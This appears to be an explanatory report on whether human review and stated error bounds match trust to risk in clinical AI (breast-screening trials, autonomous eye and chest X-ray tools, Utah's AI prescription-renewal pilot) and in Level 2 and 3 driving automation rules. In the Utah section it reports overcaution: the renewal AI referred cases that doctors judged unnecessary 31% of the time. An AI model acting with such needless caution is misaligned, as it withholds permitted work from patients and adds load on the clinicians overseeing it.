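# Human review and stated error bounds in medical and driving AI: do they match trust to risk?

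## What does it mean to match trust to risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in decisions where a mistake can injure or kill someone. In hospitals they mark suspected tumours on scans and warn staff that a patient may be getting worse. On the road they steer and brake while a driver watches. All of these systems make errors, and their users must decide in each case whether to follow or overrule them.

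Two common safeguards are human review and stated error bounds. In human review, a doctor must approve the output, or a driver must be ready to take the wheel. Engineers call this a human in the loop. A stated error bound is a limit on how often the system errs, given with a confidence level and the conditions under which it holds. For example, a maker might state that a scan reader misses at most 5% of tumours, with 95% confidence, in adults scanned on a particular type of machine. In principle the two work together, since a doctor who knows the bound knows how carefully to check the output, but neither does much good if the doctor approves everything without reading it.

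### Trust and reliance

The standard account of how people come to depend on machines is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Someone may also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out.

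People's reported attitudes are therefore a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI adviser with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See cite a more surprising result from 1993. When an automated system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency caught more of its failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%).

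Lee and See judge trust by how well it fits what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They call a good fit "calibration", though in statistics that word means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Trust has what they call poor resolution when a person trusts a system that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Trust can also be too general. A driver may trust a whole car when only its lane keeping has proved reliable, or trust the lane keeping in snow because it worked on a dry motorway.

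Overtrust tends to lead to what Parasuraman and Riley, in 1997, called misuse, which is relying on automation that does not warrant it. Distrust tends to lead to disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. More recent research mostly uses the terms over-reliance, for following wrong output, and under-reliance, for rejecting right output. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

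Parasuraman and Riley traced two kinds of trouble to misuse, failures of monitoring (now called automation complacency) and biases in decision-making (now called automation bias). Automation complacency is monitoring a system less than its failures warrant because it usually works. Automation bias is accepting automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces errors of commission, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of a harmless shadow because the software circled it, and errors of omission, as when the radiologist misses a tumour because the software circled nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

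### Why an error rate is not yet a risk

Lee and See's account matches trust to capability but leaves out how much harm an error does. Risk, in the simplest sense, is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, so an error rate that justifies reliance in one task can be too high for a task where errors are more harmful.

Suppose a program sorts a clinic's post and gets 5% of letters wrong, and each mistake takes two minutes to fix. Fixing mistakes takes an average of six seconds per letter, so spending twenty seconds checking each letter would waste time. Now suppose another program, also wrong 5% of the time, decides whether a head scan shows bleeding. A missed bleed can kill, so a check of several minutes is worthwhile. People should rely on the two programs quite differently, even though they have the same error rate.

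Errors also differ in kind, so medicine seldom relies on a single error rate. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A doctor needs a third number, the positive predictive value, to judge how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. This is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

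If a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease, it will flag 90 of the sick people and 495 of the healthy ones. Its overall error rate is about 5%, but only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, so its positive predictive value is 15%. If 2,000 of the 10,000 had the disease, the same system would raise 1,800 true alarms and 400 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 82%.

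Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common reason people neglect or abandon automation, and that these alarms often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is. A doctor who sees five false alarms for every real one has some reason to stop checking the alarms, and will then miss the real ones.

### When review makes things worse

Human review can do harm because reviewers sometimes overturn correct answers. For example, an AI that answers a yes-or-no question might err in 5% of cases, and a reviewer might catch 60% of its errors but wrongly overturn 2% of its correct answers.

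In 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong 50 times and right 950 times. The reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 errors and leaves 20, but also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 right answers, which adds 19 errors. The final error rate is 3.9%, lower than the AI's 5%. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the AI's errors, perhaps because they are tired or have come to expect the AI to be right, they fix 10, leave 40 and still add 19. The final error rate is then 5.9%, so the hospital would have had fewer errors without the reviewer.

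| Share of AI errors caught | AI errors left | Right answers spoiled | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 40 | 19 | 5.9% |

Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the reviewer fixes as many errors as they add. Here that means fixing 19 of the 50 errors, a catch rate of 38%. In general, if the AI errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its right answers, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. This equals *e* when *c* = *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*, the break-even catch rate.

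The formula implies that as an AI improves, a reviewer has to become more reluctant to overrule it, or better at choosing when to, to avoid adding more errors than they remove. If the AI's error rate drops to 1% and the reviewer still makes 2% of its right answers wrong, the reviewer would have to catch 198% of the AI's errors to break even, which is impossible.

The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that each AI error does ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds, as it might if the AI's errors were mostly missed cancers and the reviewer's were mostly unnecessary second scans. The break-even catch rate then falls from 38% to 3.8%. The reviewer who catches only 20% of the AI's errors now reduces total harm even though the error rate still rises from 5% to 5.9%, so the error rate alone can't show whether review is worth having.

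### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI is an obvious but poor way to measure reliance. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One person follows it on those 80 and overrules it on the other 20, scoring 100%. Another follows it on 60 of its right answers and all 20 of its wrong ones, scoring 60%. Both agreed with the AI 80 times. Agreement also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI, so its advice may have had no influence.

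Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a two-part measure in which people record an answer before they see the AI's advice. The first part is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on switching and 0% on keeping, and someone who always ignores it scores the opposite, so the two scores together distinguish both habits from good judgement.

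Looking at right and wrong advice separately can change how an experiment's results look. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations did not detectably help people catch errors, which is a reviewer's job.

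Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 tested lay people or paid online workers, often on tasks in which they had no expertise, so it is safer to apply the measures to clinicians than the results.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition, "Follow it when right, overrule it when wrong", because it judges people by facts they could not know when they decided. It also faults someone who followed wrong advice when the evidence was almost evenly balanced as much as someone who followed it against strong evidence. And it can lead to contradictory diagnoses. For example, the reviewer with the 20% catch rate made 59 final errors. Of these, 40 came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance, but the reviewer would have made only 50 errors by accepting everything, which looks like under-reliance.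 Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments.

Their alternative first measures how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and scores the gap by how serious the mistakes are. Part of the gap comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest from siding with it in the wrong cases.

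The second part matters more for the reviewer with the 20% catch rate. That reviewer overruled the AI 29 times, 10 correctly and 19 wrongly. Never overruling the AI would reduce the total errors from 59 to 50. Overruling it 29 times, but only when it was wrong, would reduce them to 21, provided the cases held enough information to tell the AI's errors from its correct answers.

### What counts as successful oversight

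Measures of reliance describe how people use advice. Whether the person and the AI succeed together depends on what the pair replaces, and there are two reasonable standards. The strict standard for a reviewer is that the pair must beat the AI alone. If it doesn't, the reviewer adds cost and errors, and keeping one needs another justification, such as accountability. The other standard is that the pair must do no worse than the person alone, which suits a hospital that adds software to a doctor's existing job and wants to know whether patients are safer than before.

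An arrangement can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a doctor working alone errs in 10% of cases, the AI alone errs in 5%, and the two together err in 5.9%. Patients are better off with the pair than with the doctor alone, but worse off than with the AI alone. If the doctor alone erred in only 3% of cases and the pair in 3.9%, the pair would do better than the AI but worse than the doctor. Guo and colleagues compare the pair with the better of the two working alone, so it has to pass both tests to meet their standard. They note that in many studies the pair did worse than the AI.

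Both standards assume that the person and the AI are answering the same question, and in medicine they often aren't. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that research on clinical AI has focused on whether clinicians accept or reject an output, which is often the wrong thing to measure. A model may predict the risk of death within a year while the doctor is deciding what to do this afternoon. The doctor may follow part of a recommendation, or use an explanation to discuss a decision with a patient. Even a wrong diagnosis can prompt a test that turns out to help, but an experiment that records only agreement would count the doctor as misled.

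The objection is a good one for software that forecasts or retrieves information. It is weaker where a program and a radiologist both judge whether a scan shows a tumour, or where a driver supervises a car that is steering itself. Sivaraman and colleagues would also keep reliance measures. They want experiments that place the AI in the clinician's real workflow and measure how it affects the clinician's own goals.

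## Where do people review the output of clinical AI?

How clinics build human review into an AI system determines which of the AI's mistakes a person can catch. A doctor may see the AI's advice while reading a scan, or only after giving their own opinion. The AI may set how many doctors read the scan, or clear some patients with no doctor involved. It may also draft a document that takes effect when a doctor signs it.

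Breast screening is useful for comparing these arrangements because researchers have studied several of them in very large groups of women. European programmes usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In Germany the two work independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Only about 6 in 1,000 women screened there turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images.

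### Advice on the screen and AI as a second reader

In the simplest arrangement, the clinician sees the AI's advice on screen while working. Transpara, a program from ScreenPoint Medical, gives each mammogram a risk score and marks suspicious areas on the image. The radiologist looks at the image and the marks together and then decides. This adds information but saves little work by itself, since a person still reads every image. It also leaves no record of what the radiologist would have decided without the marks, so reviewers can't tell from the files whether the advice helped or misled.

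An AI can also replace one of the two readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the ScreenTrustCAD study of this approach. One radiologist and an AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation with similar findings, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The main result comes from a simulation, in which replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

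The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the AI's threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious needed resetting. That threshold determines how many disagreements go to the doctors who settle them, so a badly set one can give those doctors too many to review or too few.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on any of these arrangements comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

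In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they also saw marks on the suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. A screening programme needs this count to learn what it missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds the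 raw counts.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it, which is a weaker claim than that AI improves screening. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below 1.20, so the AI workflow passed.

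The range also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference that ecancer reported as a 12% reduction is 11 women out of nearly 106,000, and chance could easily produce it (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues also report, only as a description, that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity counts only diagnosed cancers, so finding more at screening raises it even if few of them would otherwise have been diagnosed in the following two years. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 may reflect a chance difference between the groups, and others are probably slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have found. Some may be overdiagnosed,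 meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

The saving in labour is much clearer. In an interim analysis, radiologists did 44% less screen reading in the AI group. Using one reader instead of two halves the work on an examination, so a 44% cut implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had a single reader.

MASAI shows that a whole workflow with far less human reading kept interval cancers within the chosen margin and did not increase false alarms. A screening programme needs to know this before it switches. The result may not carry over everywhere, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. The readers were also experienced. AJMC, a US journal on managed care, reports that all but two of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

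We can't tell from the trial how much those radiologists contributed, because the AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Most examinations had one reader instead of two, and that reader saw a risk score and sometimes marks on the image. The 338 cancers found at screening could reflect a strong AI that radiologists mostly followed, or a weaker one whose misses they made up for. The marks could also have raised detection enough to hide a loss from dropping the second reader.

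Separating these effects would take more groups, such as one in which a single radiologist reads without AI and one in which the AI decides alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". That is correct, but the trial didn't test replacing them, so it also doesn't show that the remaining radiologist is necessary.

### The German safety net

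In the German study, PRAIM, software called Vara MG sorts mammograms into three groups. It tags the least suspicious, a little over half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and offers no advice on the uncertain ones in the middle. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it has what its makers call a safety net, which stays hidden while the radiologist reads. If the radiologist judges one of these mammograms unsuspicious, the software shows an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must either change the verdict or reject the alert.

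In a study by Eisemann and colleagues, 119 radiologists read mammograms from 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women. In that group, the alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 cases. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers.

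This is close to the method described earlier, in which a person's answer is recorded before they see the AI's, so it shows much more than MASAI about what the AI added. But the evidence is incomplete. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and when the study appeared nobody knew how many of those alerts, if any, had correctly pointed to cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years of follow-up.

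PRAIM also gives a rough measure of what human review adds. Radiologists still read the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the AI tagged as normal. They sent 8,032 to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read them. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than with double reading. Reading those mammograms found 20 cancers, but it also took radiologists' time and led to nearly 1,900 recalls of healthy women. Whether the 20 cancers justify this depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, as in the break-even calculation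 above.

PRAIM's overall results are less secure than MASAI's because PRAIM did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it for the mammograms already tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software could enlarge all four of a patient's images at once. This left the comparison group with too many suspicious cases.

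The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. A statistical correction for the radiologists' habits changed these to 6.7 and 5.7, which gives the 17.6% increase. The correction held up in several checks, but most of the reported benefit depends on it. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

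### Systems that act alone and refer the rest

Some systems already routinely clear patients without a human reader. The best known is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no result. No specialist looks at the images before the patient gets the result.

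Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Roughly one in eight people with the disease would therefore go home with a negative result. A specialist would see the false alarms and could correct them, but only next year's test or the patient's symptoms would reveal the missed cases.

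Software for chest X-rays works in a similar way. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in 2022. It writes the final report when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. These systems must miss very few abnormal X-rays, which limits how much work they save. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool on X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, so it could have reported about 8% of all the X-rays without a radiologist.

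The tool's sensitivity was 99.1%, yet 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, or about one in 13. Nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in the study were abnormal, and the share of wrong clearances would be far lower at a clinic where most people are healthy. (How such systems decide which cases to keep is a subject of its own, covered later.)

Mammography is moving toward having AI class low-risk scans as normal. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* describes a Spanish trial, published in 2026, in which Transpara did this. The company notes that the FDA has not cleared this use.

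### Drafts that a doctor must sign

Many AI tools now draft text for a clinician to approve, such as a reply to a patient's message. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, says this shifts the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. The agency adds that this works only if people review consistently, which they do not always do.

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions, with a doctor's signature required only temporarily. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract.

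The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out each step in renewing a prescription. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their medicine. The AI system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

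Human review becomes lighter in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises that the system must show "consistent safety" in phase one, as well as reach enough patients, before the pilot moves on. But the contract lists benchmarks, including how often doctors agree with the AI, without giving a pass mark for any of them. Even if none of the 250 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

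The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, or about 100 of the next 1,000 patients, but the contract and the state's April letter both call for a review of every renewal. The article may be wrong, or the terms may have changed, since the contract lets the state amend the plan in writing.

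The state has published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second doctor then looked at the disputed cases. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

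For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22. Those prescriptions would reach a pharmacy once doctors stop checking in advance. They may not be dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

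The 97% is also generous, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves. The State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure whether patients did well. The sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors made the judgements, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

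In other cases the AI was too cautious, and doctors thought 31% of its referrals to them were unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state called such overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does so after phase one, the system that acts alone will differ slightly from the one doctors checked.

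Many doctors object to the plan. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review applies only in phase one, and Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. The American College of Physicians (2026) had urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

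LaRocco, Tan and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026). Only 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval, even for patients without complex conditions. At most 5% supported letting it write new prescriptions or renew high-risk drugs without approval. The team recruited through email lists, so the sample may not represent clinicians in general.

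### Time, information and authority

Review can work only if the reviewer has time to look, enough information to spot a mistake, and the power to stop it from doing harm. The arrangements are based on quite different assumptions about all three.

| Arrangement | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice during reading | To examine the whole image as well as the marks | The image shows what the AI missed | To ignore the advice |
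| AI second reader or safety net | To reconsider a case after a disagreement | The image shows who is right | To side with either reader, or reject the alert |
| Triage | For one reader to do the work of two | A low score does not distract from visible signs | To act on a suspicion despite a low score |
| AI acts alone | For referred cases only | None about the patients the AI clears | Over referred cases only |
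| Signed drafts | To check the facts before signing | The draft includes everything relevant | To refuse or change the draft |

PRAIM is one of the few studies to measure the time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal, 30 seconds on one without a tag and 99 seconds on one with a safety-net alert. The tags may have done what their designers intended, which was to move attention to the difficult cases. But 16 seconds could also mean that radiologists had begun to trust the tag and look less carefully. Reading times can't distinguish the two, particularly since mammograms tagged as normal are probably easier to read. (Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors is a question for a later section.)

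Reading low-risk cases carefully takes a lot of time. Reading PRAIM's 154,891 normal-tagged mammograms once, at the mean of 39 seconds each, takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. A hospital that has bought AI to save labour will be tempted to cut that time first. Oskowitz told Perrone that he wants doctors to manage thousands more patients than they can today, which would leave far less time for each one.

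The main weakness of signed drafts is that the reviewer may lack information the AI did not collect. A radiologist checking an AI's marks can see the whole image, including anything the AI overlooked, but Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, told Perrone that a blood thinner can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new ulcer, a doctor could approve the renewal without knowing the risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state's slides now list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

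A reviewer's authority depends on when the review happens as well as on the reviewer's rank. In phase one, a Doctronic doctor can stop a renewal before the patient receives the drug. Pharmacists can also send any renewal back to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point. In phase two, the doctor reviews the decision after the prescription has gone out, when the patient may already have taken the medicine.

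## Where do people supervise automated driving?

A driver who supervises a car has to judge its steering and braking as they happen, whereas a doctor who reviews an AI's output usually judges one finished answer at a time. How much supervision the car needs depends on its level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines these levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

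A Level 1 car controls either its steering or its speed. A Level 2 car controls both, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct any mistakes. A Level 3 car does all the driving under set conditions, such as on a motorway in dry weather, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver under its set conditions, and must bring itself to a safe stop if it can't continue.

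The levels describe how the car and the person divide the work, not how well the car drives. The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road the whole time, even if the car gets through an hour of city traffic without a mistake. In a Level 3 car, the driver can read the news while the system is driving, though it may work only in slow motorway queues.

| Level | Who drives | The person's job | If the person does nothing |
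|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, with the car assisting | Watch constantly and correct mistakes at once | The car gives warnings and then stops, but it may crash first |
| 3 | The car, under set conditions | Take over on request | The car stops |
| 4 | The car, under set conditions | Answer occasional questions from a remote centre | The car waits or pulls over |

### Level 2: constant watching

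In Europe, an authority must approve a car's systems before the maker can sell them, whereas US makers certify their own cars, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains. Many of the European rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE calls Level 2 systems driver control assistance systems, and its rules for them are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). It warns in the introduction that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. Much of the regulation is meant to prevent this by having the system monitor the driver.

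Before a Level 2 system can start steering, the driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must be able to monitor them. Cars typically monitor drivers with sensors in the steering wheel and a camera pointed at the driver's face. In the original version of the regulation, a driver counts as disengaged if their hands leave the wheel or their eyes leave the areas that matter for driving. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. If the driver looks away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h and doesn't look back, the car must respond by the following times.

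| Seconds since the driver looked away | Latest point for this response | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A request to look at the road | 140 m |
| 8 | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 220 m |
| 13 | An alert telling the driver to take control | 360 m |
| 18 | The start of an automatic stop | 500 m |

These are upper limits, and a maker can design the car to warn sooner or to skip stages. The limits for keeping hands off the wheel are looser. The car must ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it detects that the driver's eyes are on the road. A stronger request must follow within 10 seconds, and the automatic stop must start within another 10. A driver could therefore keep their hands off the wheel for up to 25 seconds, or 30 if their eyes are on the road, before the car begins to stop.

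A system that can change lanes must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane during an automatic stop on a motorway, when that is safe. After more than one of these stops, the car must keep the system off until the driver restarts the car. This minimum is lenient because a driver could ignore every warning, let the car begin to stop, and then switch the system back on.

Drivers can also defeat the monitoring without ignoring any warnings. Someone might read a phone for four seconds at a time and glance up in between. A glance of 200 milliseconds can be enough to count as looking back, although makers must deal with repeated short glances in some way, such as by requiring a longer look. A driver might also watch the road while thinking about something else, and UNECE acknowledges that current systems can't directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task.

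The warnings also respond to the driver's behaviour, not to the danger ahead. If the car mistakes a stationary lorry for open road, an attentive driver gets no warning and has to notice the mistake unaided. The regulation requires automatic emergency braking as a backup, but a Level 2 system need only "aim to detect" when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. The manufacturer must list any limits the system can't detect and persuade the approval authority that they don't make it unsafe.

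In return, the car must stay easy to override. Its actions must leave the driver enough time to react, and turning the wheel against it must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to lift a 5 kg bag.

UNECE has since relaxed the rule on hands. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarises amendments that let systems skip the hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves. A UN working party endorsed further amendments in January 2026, which the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, describes in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). These amendments would let a car overtake without asking the driver, who could have their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere.

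Norway's delegate raised the concern that these features might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, and China's asked for evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems, which doesn't answer China's question. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.

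### Level 3: taking over on request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main UN rules for Level 3 and covers automated lane keeping systems. It allows them to drive at up to 130 km/h (originally 60 km/h) on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. While the system is on, it must do all the driving, including emergency braking. Where the regulation gives no specific test, the system must limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

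The driver may be able to watch a film on the car's screen, if national law allows it, but not sleep or climb into the back. The car must detect at least two signs every 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, moving their head or touching the controls. If it doesn't, it gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, starts to hand back control. It also starts to hand back control if the driver unbuckles their seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

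The request to take over, called a transition demand, interrupts the film. The car keeps driving and must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, changing lanes first if it can do so and if that reduces the risk.

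A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. A Level 3 car must therefore be able to drive safely for nearly 20 seconds after detecting that a person needs to take over. For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must signal the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before getting there. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must signal as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may start to stop immediately, without giving the driver the 10 seconds.

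(Whether 10 seconds is long enough for someone absorbed in a film is a question for a later section.)

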